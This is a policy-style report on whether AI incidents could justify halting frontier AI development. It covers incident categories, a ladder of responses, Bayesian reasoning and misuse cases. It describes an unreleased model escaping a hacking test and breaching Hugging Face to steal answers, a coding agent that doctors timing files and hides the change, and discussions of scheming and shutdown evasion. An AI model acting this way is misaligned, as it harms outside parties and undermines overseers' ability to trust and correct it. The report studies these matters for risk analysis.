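# What Kind of AI Incident Could Count Against Frontier AI Development Itself

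## Incidents, narrow fixes and halts

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone or comes close to doing so. Companies and governments usually respond by changing how people can use the system, for example by adding a filter, closing an account or bringing a lawsuit. Occasionally an incident raises the question of whether anyone should keep building more capable systems at all.

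Suppose a criminal gets a chatbot to write fraudulent emails. The company that runs the chatbot has a reason to ban the criminal and train the chatbot to refuse such requests. It has much less reason to cancel its next model, since the intent to defraud came from a person. Now suppose a model under test breaks out of the test without being told to and attacks another company's computers. Models built by the AI developer OpenAI did this in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In such a case there is no customer to ban, the behaviour came from the way the developer made the model, and the developer may be about to make a stronger one by much the same method. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that after the breach OpenAI paused parts of its training over safety for the first time.

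Banning the criminal is a *narrow fix*, a remedy that does not affect scale-up. *Scale-up* means raising capability through larger training runs, more reinforcement learning (a training method explained below) or research that AI systems help carry out. A *halt* is a stop to scale-up, by one developer or by all of them. It interrupts *frontier development*, which is the training of AI systems more capable than any that exist, by whichever developers lead at the time.

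Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether it must cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The OECD counts only events that lead to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of rights. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in much the same way. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near misses. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, includes one kind of event that need not cause harm: a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So a model that engineers catch halfway out of a test environment may be an incident under California's law but not under the OECD's definition. The wider definition is better for deciding whether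 to halt development, because a near miss can reveal as much about a model as a disaster.

### Classes of incident

*Misuse* is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps cause. For example, a man might have a model write letters imitating a bank's fraud department, then use them to empty pensioners' accounts.

An *accident* is unintended harm caused by error or malfunction. For example, a hospital's scheduling program might read 4 March as 3 April and cancel a month of dialysis appointments.

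*Visible misalignment* is observed behaviour in which a system competently pursues something its developers did not want. For example, a programmer asks a coding agent (a model that can act on a computer as well as write text) to make a slow program pass a speed test. The agent finds the file where the test records its timings, edits the numbers and deletes traces of the change. Unlike the scheduling program, which failed at its task, the coding agent succeeded at something nobody had asked for.

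These definitions are close to those in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, which sorts risks by who, if anyone, is the adversary. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. What the paper calls mistakes have no adversary and happen because the world is complicated. The two sets of definitions differ in two ways. Misuse in the paper is always against the developer's wishes, whereas the definition above also covers a company or state that turns its own system on other people. Misalignment in the paper requires that the system "knowingly" cause harm, a word the researchers admit they use very broadly. Visible misalignment depends only on what observers saw the system do and does not require harm.

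An accident can be somebody's fault, but some people hear the word "accident" as excusing whoever was careless. That objection recurs in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

A fourth class is harder to see because it has no single culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that discussions of misuse and accidents focus on the last step in a chain of causes, the person who abused the technology or the machine that went wrong. They proposed adding *structural risk*, in which competition or incentives produce the harm. Their test is whether the danger would drop much if one person or organisation behaved better. If it would not, the problem lies in the situation. Their historical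 example is the European railways of 1914. The railways worked as intended, but on one reading of how the First World War began, their interlocking timetables forced generals to mobilise all at once or not at all, which pushed governments that mostly thought they were defending themselves into a general war.

Frontier development itself arguably has this structure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They said that each company and each country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

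The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It is the most widely backed survey of the field, drawing on over 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies.

| Class | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
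| Accident | Mistakes | Malfunctions (reliability challenges) |
| Visible misalignment | Misalignment | Malfunctions (loss of control), in part |
| Structural risk | Structural risks | Systemic risks, in part |

Neither partial match is close. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean the effects of very wide use of AI, such as lost jobs or weaker critical thinking, while structural risk concerns the pressures that lead people to take chances, including in the laboratory. Their "malfunctions" category includes both the botched dialysis schedule and *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. That grouping may suit a survey of risks, but it is awkward for anyone deciding whether to halt, because a scheduling error can be fixed with a better scheduler, while building a better system is not obviously the right response to one that resists correction.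 The agent that doctored its timings falls somewhere between the two, since its developers can still switch it off but it was not simply broken.

Real events often belong to more than one class. In 2018 a self-driving car being tested by Uber killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death a plain accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash was an accident, since nobody wanted it, but it was also structural. A company that saw only the accident would have tried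 to fix it by improving the vision system.

Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same event differently.

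### How a frontier model is made

The stage of development at which an incident happens can matter as much as the kind of incident. Bengio and colleagues describe six stages, from collecting data to updating a product already in use, but four steps are enough here.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

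The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, the most important of several kinds of further training. The model attempts tasks, and the developer's software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. For mathematics and programming, it often comes from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Most recent gains in capability have come from work after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer on each problem, rather than from making models larger, so a halt that covered only pretraining would miss much of the scale-up.

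Developers usually alternate between training a model and *testing* it. They check what it can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers, and whether its safeguards hold. Some of these tests require switching safeguards off.

*Release* is the last step, and it can be partial. A developer may use a model internally long before any customer does. If it sells access over the internet, it keeps the model on its own machines and can change or remove it, but once it publishes the weights for download, nobody can recall them.

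An incident after release usually involves a product the company can patch and a user it can ban. An incident during reinforcement learning or testing may involve neither. The July breach came out of testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes how the company prepared a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, distinguishes malicious people using the model from the model taking unauthorised actions of its own. It notes that unauthorised actions are also a danger inside the company before release.

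### A ladder of responses

The possible responses to an incident form a rough ladder.

1. **Patch or filter.** The developer repairs a flaw, trains the model to refuse a type of request, or adds software that blocks harmful inputs and outputs.
2. **Account ban or restricted access.** The developer shuts out an abuser, or limits a dangerous ability to users it has vetted. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities would go first to a small group of testers.
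3. **Liability.** Courts or legislators make somebody pay for the harm. Senate negotiators in Washington want to place a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Who should pay is often unclear. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes the difficulty of attributing an incident to the AI system as opposed to its user, owner or manufacturer.
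4. **Withdrawal of a model.** The developer takes a model off the market, or a government keeps it off. The draft that Stan describes would give Washington the power to block unsafe models. For a model with published weights this rung hardly exists.
5. **One developer pauses a training run.** In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, with its largest planned run still on hold. A pause need not follow an incident. Anthropic, a rival developer, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and said that no particular security incident had prompted the decision, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *人类可能控制不住AI了，两大巨头接连发出警告* (2026).
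6. **A national or industry-wide halt to scale-up.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal department had written safety rules, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).
7. **An international halt.** Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, restrict research that leads toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task), and track the chips to verify that everyone complied.

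Rungs 1 to 4 act on products: they change who may use a finished model, for what, and at whose expense. Banning an account, or even withdrawing a model, does not stop the training of its successor. Rungs 5 to 7 act on development and leave existing products largely alone. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would preserve access to current AI applications, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* likewise expects that people could keep deploying systems at least as powerful as today's. Even the strictest international halt might therefore leave the fraudster in the opening example able to use his chatbot.

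For this reason, a halt differs from narrower responses in kind as well as degree. The ladder ranks responses by how much of AI development they stop and how many parties have to agree. Higher rungs do not always cost more, since a company might lose more by withdrawing its best-selling model than by pausing one run for two weeks. The number of parties matters a great deal between rungs 5 and 7 because of the structural problem described in the employees' statement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

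The line between products and development blurs in places. A government that blocks a model's release also cuts off sales that would have paid for the next one. The Sanders–Casar bill would regulate both, requiring companies to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to train its successor, which would slow development without stopping it.

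### The meaning of "warning shot"

People who expect a halt often expect a *warning shot* to cause it, but they use the phrase for events of very different sizes. The wiki entry *Warning shot* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin by making people more worried about later catastrophes, and calls any lesser event that raises concern a "warning sign". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that favours an immediate halt, uses the term for events that could settle the argument for one, often by causing harm well short of extinction.

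OpenAI used a much lower threshold for a warning shot. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called the July breach a warning shot "for us and for the world", although the breach was nowhere near a global catastrophe. From here on, this report uses "warning shot" to mean an event short of irreversible catastrophe that people take as evidence of a worse one to come, which is broad enough to include the breach.

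However much damage an event does, it is a warning shot only if people take it as one. One engineer may read a breakout as the first sign of systems that nobody can contain, while a colleague with the same logs may see a badly configured server, since repaired. Even people who agree that an event is a warning may disagree about what it warns of. OpenAI took the breach as evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards", which supports better safeguards at least as much as a halt, though the company added that it would pace capabilities where its safeguards fell behind.

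## How an incident can be evidence against further scale-up

Anyone who cites an incident as a reason to stop building more capable systems has to show that future systems will share its cause, that they would do at least as much harm, and that nothing less drastic than a halt would prevent that harm. Most incidents don't meet all three conditions. For instance, the misread date that cancelled a month of dialysis is, if anything, a reason to build a better program.

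### Five tests

Five questions help to sort the incidents that can support such an argument from those that cannot.

1. Does the cause lie in how developers train models, or in what one user or operator did?
2. Does the hazard grow as models become more capable?
3. Do other developers' models share the cause?
4. Would the available fixes remove the cause, or only this instance of it?
5. Did the harm arise before release, where rules about products do not reach?

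Behavior that comes from training will probably recur in a developer's next model, because the developer will train it in much the same way. Other causes can be removed, for instance by banning a fraudster or repairing a badly configured server. Real incidents tend to involve both kinds of cause, as the July breach did. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI was running a hacking test on an unreleased model with its guardrails off when the model broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, denied that the agent had gone rogue, saying that it had a task and cheated. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blamed the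 operator, arguing that the agents "were not properly restricted" and followed a logical path to an outside server.

Hugging Face would probably have been safe if the same model had been tested in a well-sealed environment, or if a model with no tendency to cheat had been tested in the same leaky one. The breach therefore had one cause in the operator's conduct and another in the model, and Higgins's criticism, even if it is entirely right, deals only with the operator. Woodward's remark arguably makes the model's part look worse. Cheating of this kind is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in training or testing by a route the designers did not intend, and a model that does it has presumably learned the wrong disposition toward the score.

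Scale-up helps reduce hazards that shrink as models improve, but hacking ability tends to grow. Willison describes a benchmark called ExploitGym, which gives AI agents 898 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities and checks whether they can turn each one into a working attack. Most models solved fewer than 15, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 54, its successor GPT-5.5 solved 120, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157. Newer models don't always do better, since Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. The benchmark measures what a model can do when told to attack, while the danger of a breakout also depends on how often a model would attack unasked. If the next model were twice as good at hacking but ten times less inclined to do it without permission, breakouts would be less of a worry, though misuse would not.

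Who ought to stop depends mostly on whether other developers share the cause. If the cause is a training method that only one company uses, that company can halt while its rivals continue. But if they all use the method, a pause at one company just means that the next incident happens at another. The ExploitGym results only partly establish whether the cause is shared. Models from two rival companies both had the ability, but finding out whether they share the inclination would require running the same test on each company's models with the same safeguards off.

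Developers find some fix for nearly every incident within days, but the fix may leave the cause in place even if people take the problem as solved. In the case of the coding agent that doctored its timings, the developer can lock the file, but the agent may then alter the clock. To remove the cause, the developer would have to change the training so that it no longer rewards doctoring results, then check on unfamiliar tasks that the change had worked. If the developer knows how to do that, a halt need last only as long as the repair. The case for a long halt depends on nobody yet knowing how to remove the cause.

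The timing of an incident matters because the mildest remedies apply only to products. No condition on the sale of the model that attacked Hugging Face would have prevented the attack, so the remedy had to apply to development. It could still be something short of a halt, such as a rule that companies run dangerous tests only on machines with no route to the internet.

Some of these questions matter more than others. If the hazard shrinks as models become more capable, the incident cannot count against further scale-up, whatever the other answers are. Timing matters less, since an incident that happened after release can still count if its cause lies in training and no known fix removes it.

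### How far to change one's mind

Even an incident that does well on all five tests is only evidence, and evidence comes in degrees. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to use in terms of odds:

**odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the incident was under two rival assumptions:

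**likelihood ratio = P(incident, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(incident, if the hypothesis is false)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that scale-up by current methods leads to loss of control. Then a model breaks out of a test. She estimates that such a breakout had a 60% chance of happening by now if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Because the breakout was twice as likely if the hypothesis is true, her odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and her probability rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%.

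| Likelihood ratio | Odds before | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 to 9 | 1.2 to 9 | about 12% |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | about 18% |
| 5 | 1 to 9 | 5 to 9 | about 36% |

Even a ratio of 5 leaves her thinking that loss of control will probably not happen. To raise her estimate to 50%, the incident would have to be nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Her answers to the tests affect the ratio. A breakout that came entirely from one engineer's carelessness would have a ratio close to 1, because people misconfigure servers whether or not the hypothesis is true. A tendency that training produces in several companies' models, and that gets worse with capability, should get a higher ratio.

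An event that both sides predicted also has a ratio near 1, however much damage, press coverage or public alarm it causes. Suppose people who expect loss of control had given a 95% chance that an AI model would hack a real company by the end of 2026, and people who do not expect it had given 90%. The ratio is then 1.06, and the official's 10% rises to 10.5%. Something similar applies to part of the July breach. Barry (2026) argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already given people reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. The breach was therefore weak evidence about what models *can* do. It was stronger evidence about what a model *would* do without instructions, on which the two sides may well have disagreed beforehand. People who disagree about how much the breach proved are often working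 from different descriptions of it.

Several incidents together can be stronger evidence than one. If the official saw three, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios would multiply to 8 and raise her probability from 10% to 47%. But the ratios can be multiplied this way only if the incidents are independent, and three breakouts through the same security hole in the same week would be little more evidence than one.

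If a breakout would raise her estimate, a period in which models could have broken out but did not must lower it. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a forum post, argues this way about *scheming*, in which a model performs well in training as a strategy to protect its own long-term goals. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can plan, know a great deal about AI training and sometimes reward hack. Yet the post finds no trace of scheming in what they write during ordinary training. That should reassure people somewhat, unless they think a schemer would keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning.

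Forecasting in advance gives some protection against picking a ratio after the event to suit a conclusion one already liked. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the chance of scheming at about 25% for the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete, and stressed the importance of knowing how much of the uncertainty would be resolved by various future points. A government could likewise write down, before any incident happens, which incidents would change its view and by how much.

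The estimates that go into this kind of update can still be unreliable. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* points out that forming a likelihood ratio requires understanding each hypothesis well enough to imagine living in a world where it is true. Someone who finds loss of control absurd will have trouble estimating how many breakouts to expect before it happens.

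A single probability can also hide how little the forecaster knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The die could have anywhere from one to four stars, but you might still put the chance of rolling one at one in three. Lohn proposes that experts split their confidence into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. A forecast of 25% could then stand for 25%, 75% and no ignorance, or for 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% ignorance. An expert with the second split has hardly any evidence, and would probably change their forecast much more than an expert with the first when some arrived. The official's 10% could reflect either kind of split.

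### What forecasters said would move them

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how people would respond. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

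The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Participants in such projects often fail to converge. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

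The participants also said what they would believe if certain things happened by 2030. One of these was "escalating warning shots". It required two disasters caused by AI:

- a first event, or series of related events, that killed at least 10,000 people or did at least $1 billion of damage within three days;
- a second, within three years of the first, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $10 billion of damage within three days.

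The table gives median forecasts of existential catastrophe, assuming each event had happened. Participants spent about ten minutes on some forecasts and about an hour on others.

| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Sceptics (began at 0.10%) | Concerned (began at 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 32% |
| Escalating warning shots | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 37% |
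| Escalating warning shots | 1 hour | 1.3% | 17% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 10 minutes | 0.20% | 30% |
| Evaluators find that models can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown | 1 hour | 1.0% | 25% |

In the original report, the pair of escalating warning shots raised the sceptics' median from 0.10% to 0.32% after ten minutes' thought, and to 1.3% after an hour's. One online commentator gave the figure as 0.25%, which is the report's figure for the single disaster, and took this as a sign that even a very large disaster would hardly move the sceptics. A move from 0.10% to 1.3% implies a likelihood ratio of about 13, far stronger than any in the official's table. The sceptics were willing to learn from such disasters, but their original odds were so low that multiplying them by 13 still gives a low probability. They also thought the disasters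 very unlikely, with a median of 0.25%.

The concerned group's hour-long forecast fell from 25% to 17%. The most likely explanation is that they expected the disasters to frighten people into acting. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their overall forecasts during the project cited the growing policy response to AI. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of the world's population. This makes the 17% hard to use in an argument about halting. If a forecaster lowers her forecast after two disasters because she expects them to cause a halt, the lower forecast is not a reason to forgo the halt. The official's hypothesis avoids this problem because it is about what happens if scale-up continues.

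The definition of the disasters also groups events that the five tests would separate. It covers both harm by an AI acting on its own and a terrorist using AI to build a far deadlier biological weapon than he could have built without it. A forecaster who thought of the terrorist might trust better filters and tighter access, while one who thought of the autonomous AI might not.

The event in the table most similar to the July breach is the attempt to disable a system that had sought power, because the study counted autonomous hacking as power-seeking. It moved the sceptics by a ratio of about 2 and the concerned by about 1.3, so both groups, asked in advance, treated an event of roughly this type as modest evidence.

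The finding by evaluators did the most to bring the two sides together, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair, learning whether evaluators had made the finding would be expected to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Individuals interpreted the same finding in opposite ways. One sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, fearing an AI that spread like a virus and worked in secret. A concerned participant would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system that let evaluators see such abilities would most likely be well behaved.

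Some striking events would barely have changed the participants' estimates. One was AI solving, by 2030, at least one of a short list of famous mathematical problems that were open in 2023. The concerned gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. Few events in the study would have astonished outsiders more, yet the sceptics said their estimate would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not, and the concerned said theirs would be 20% and about 24%. An unlikely event can have a ratio near 1 because the ratio depends only on how likely the event is on one hypothesis relative to the other.

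All these numbers are rough. Each group had 11 people, the forecasts date from 2023, and the concerned group's answer on escalating warning shots changed direction between the ten-minute and one-hour versions.

### Why the same belief can lead to different decisions

Suppose an incident has moved somebody to 18%. Whether she should now support a halt depends on things the incident may have told her nothing about. In the simplest comparison, a halt is worth its cost when

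**p × r × L > C**

where *p* is the probability of loss of control if scale-up continues, *r* is the share of that risk the halt would remove, *L* is how bad loss of control would be, and *C* is what the halt would cost in delayed medicines, lost income and so on.

In another example with invented numbers, Ana, Ben and Chloe all began at 10% and moved to 18% after a breakout with a likelihood ratio of 2. They agree that an international halt would remove half the risk, and they all rate its downsides as 1.

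Ana thinks loss of control would be permanent and 100 times as bad as the halt. By her estimate, the halt would prevent an expected 0.18 × 0.5 × 100 = 9 times as much harm as it causes, so she supports it. Ben expects that people would regain control, and that the damage would be expensive but only 5 times as bad as the halt. His estimate is 0.45 times, so he opposes it. They agree about the evidence. Ben would still oppose the halt at 36% rather than 18%, because his estimate would rise only to 0.9.

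The breakout did not change either of their minds about halting, since Ana already supported a halt at 10%, where her expected saving was 5. It did change the mind of Chloe, who thinks loss of control would be 14 times as bad as the halt. Her expected saving rose from 0.7 at 10% to nearly 1.3 at 18%. A weaker incident, with a ratio of 1.2, would have left her at 12% and still opposed. An incident can therefore change many people's beliefs while changing very few votes, and its political effect depends on how many people are, like Chloe, close enough to the threshold to switch sides.

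The share of risk that a halt would remove can matter as much as the size of the loss. If Ana learned that only one country would halt, she might cut her estimate of that share from a half to a twentieth. Her expected saving would fall to 0.9, and she would support the narrower halt only if it had smaller downsides. For the same reason, she might back a two-week pause at a single company at a probability much lower than 18%, provided the company used the time to repair something.

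Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a pause, under enforced international agreements to stop AI capabilities research for at least six months. The median concerned participant would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 9% if such agreements came into force by 2030, and at about 22% otherwise. The sceptics' medians were 0.09% and 0.10%. These differences overstate the effect of the pause itself, because a world that agreed to one would probably be safer in other ways too. Taken at face value, though, they imply that the concerned participant should support the pause if catastrophe were more than about 8 times as bad as the pause, and the sceptic only if it were more than 10,000 times as bad.

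That difference is less decisive than it sounds, because the catastrophe in question is human extinction or something close to it, which plenty of people would rate as more than 10,000 times as bad as six months' delay. Some of the sceptics seem to have felt this too. One, who put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 0.2%, wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

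## Misuse: why blame goes to the user, and when it reaches the developer

Most reported AI incidents involve someone who meant to do harm. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports 370 incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them, or 57%, to malicious actors. The article it cites for these numbers is from 2024, so they probably come from an online tracker run by the project behind that article, the MIT AI Risk Repository. The tracker uses a language model to sort reports that experts and members of the public send to the AI Incident Database.

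Reporting is voluntary, so the count depends on what people notice and choose to report. A woman who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam may well report it, while a company whose model misbehaves in testing may prefer not to. Only 2% of the tracker's incidents happened before deployment. The malicious incidents are overwhelmingly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and about half of all reported incidents in the repository's timeline involve systems that generate images, voices or video. A halt to frontier development would leave those systems running. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to how strongly misuse counts against building more capable models, and a few larger cases are more informative.

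### Two break-ins and what followed

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, the coding agent built on its model Claude. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it blamed a group that it was highly confident was backed by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secrets it had uncovered.

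Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, warned the organisations affected and passed information to the authorities. Afterwards it expanded its monitoring and improved its classifiers, the programs that flag malicious requests.

The second case was a much larger theft from the Mexican government. Live Science reported in *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* that intruders broke into nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. They took 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and millions of property records. Claude generated and carried out about 75% of the remote activity, and an OpenAI model helped the thieves interpret the stolen data.

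These figures come from Gambit Security, an Israeli company that found the evidence, and some are disputed. Claims Journal reported in *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) that Mexico's electoral institute had found no unauthorised access and that the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. OpenAI said its models had refused to help, but Gambit counted 2,597 reports on the stolen data that the thieves had produced with one of those models. Gambit also had some reason to want attention, because it announced $61 million of funding on the day it published. Nobody seems to dispute that a serious theft took place, and both AI companies banned the accounts involved.

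Each case had a culprit to blame from the start, although nobody could name the one in Mexico. Gambit did not link the theft to any known group and doubted that a foreign government was behind it. People could still blame the unidentified thief, and they naturally think of the software a thief uses as a tool. Anthropic wrote that the spies had "manipulated our Claude Code tool", which makes the company sound like another victim. "Tool" is an odd word for something that did most of the work, but it is right in one important respect, because Claude would not have attacked these organisations if people had not directed it to. In the July breach of Hugging Face, by contrast, nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack the company.

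When people see an incident as a criminal using a tool, the remedies are fairly obvious. The developer takes the tool away (rung 2 of the ladder) and makes it harder to abuse (rung 1). Liability (rung 3) is harder to apply here, because one suspect is a group backed by a foreign state and the other is unknown. Victims would have to pursue the AI companies, which could answer that the intruders broke their terms of use and that Claude had refused some of the requests.

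The two break-ins still do better on the five tests than this response suggests. They fail the test about origin, because the intent came from users, and the test about timing, because the models were already on sale. They do better on the other three, because hacking ability tends to grow with capability, the thieves in Mexico used models from two developers, and banning a customer doesn't remove the ability. But the break-ins are weak evidence because people who favour a halt and people who oppose one had both expected criminals to use capable models, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

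### Defence as a reason to build more

Anthropic acknowledged that its disclosure raised an awkward question about AI models: "why continue to develop and release them?" It answered that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence. Its investigators had relied on Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data in the case. On this view, a severe enough attack is a reason to develop better models sooner.

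The security company Dragos drew a similar lesson from one part of the Mexican breach, an intrusion at Monterrey's water utility. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. Claude recognised by itself that one server was a route toward the waterworks' control systems. The attempt to get in through that server failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the controls. Dragos concluded that AI had given the intruder speed rather than new abilities, and it recommended better monitoring and stronger basic security.

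A hospital under attack from people with AI is better off having AI too, which is a reason to give hospitals the models that already exist. This argument from defence supports building stronger models only if attackers will soon have stronger ones anyway, because some other developer will supply them. That is a good reason for one company not to stop alone. It is a much weaker objection to an international halt, because attackers' models would largely stop improving too and hospitals would have time to catch up.

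The argument also assumes that better models help defenders at least as much as attackers. Anthropic itself has given some reason to doubt this. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to rework its malware whenever security products began to recognise it. Defenders used to put a burden on such groups each time they learned to detect a program. Anthropic thinks AI has shifted that burden back to defenders, and that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can.

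Defenders have some advantages. They know their own networks, and a developer can give them a new model before anyone else, as OpenAI chose to do with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. But a head start of a few weeks does little for a town waterworks that takes a year to install a repair. The companies making the argument may be right, but Anthropic sells models, Dragos and Gambit sell protection, and none of them would gain from concluding that development should stop.

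### A pandemic that nobody can trace

Suppose a man with a little laboratory training starts an epidemic with help from a chatbot, without which he would have failed. A year and a half later, the disease has killed two million people. Even an attack this deadly might not turn the public against AI development, because investigators might never learn that AI was involved.

Investigators would first need to establish that somebody had released the disease on purpose. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of one virus already circulating in nature would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. If investigators found who did it, they would then have to find that person's conversations with the chatbot. A company that stores only the conversations its filters flag will not have the ones the filters missed. Even if the company kept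 the conversations, it may be reluctant to come forward.

There may be no company records if he used an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developers of such models cannot watch how people use them or trace a particular misuse to its source.

Even a complete transcript might not settle the matter, because someone would still have to show that the chatbot's help made a difference. Anthropic's report includes five cases of scientists who used Claude for biological research with possible military uses. In one, a researcher spent weeks consulting Claude about work on a dangerous form of bird flu. Anthropic's safeguards had limited the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. It did not claim that any of the scientists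 meant harm, since the same research could lead to vaccines. If one of them had later caused an outbreak, the company could plausibly have argued that it would have happened without Claude.

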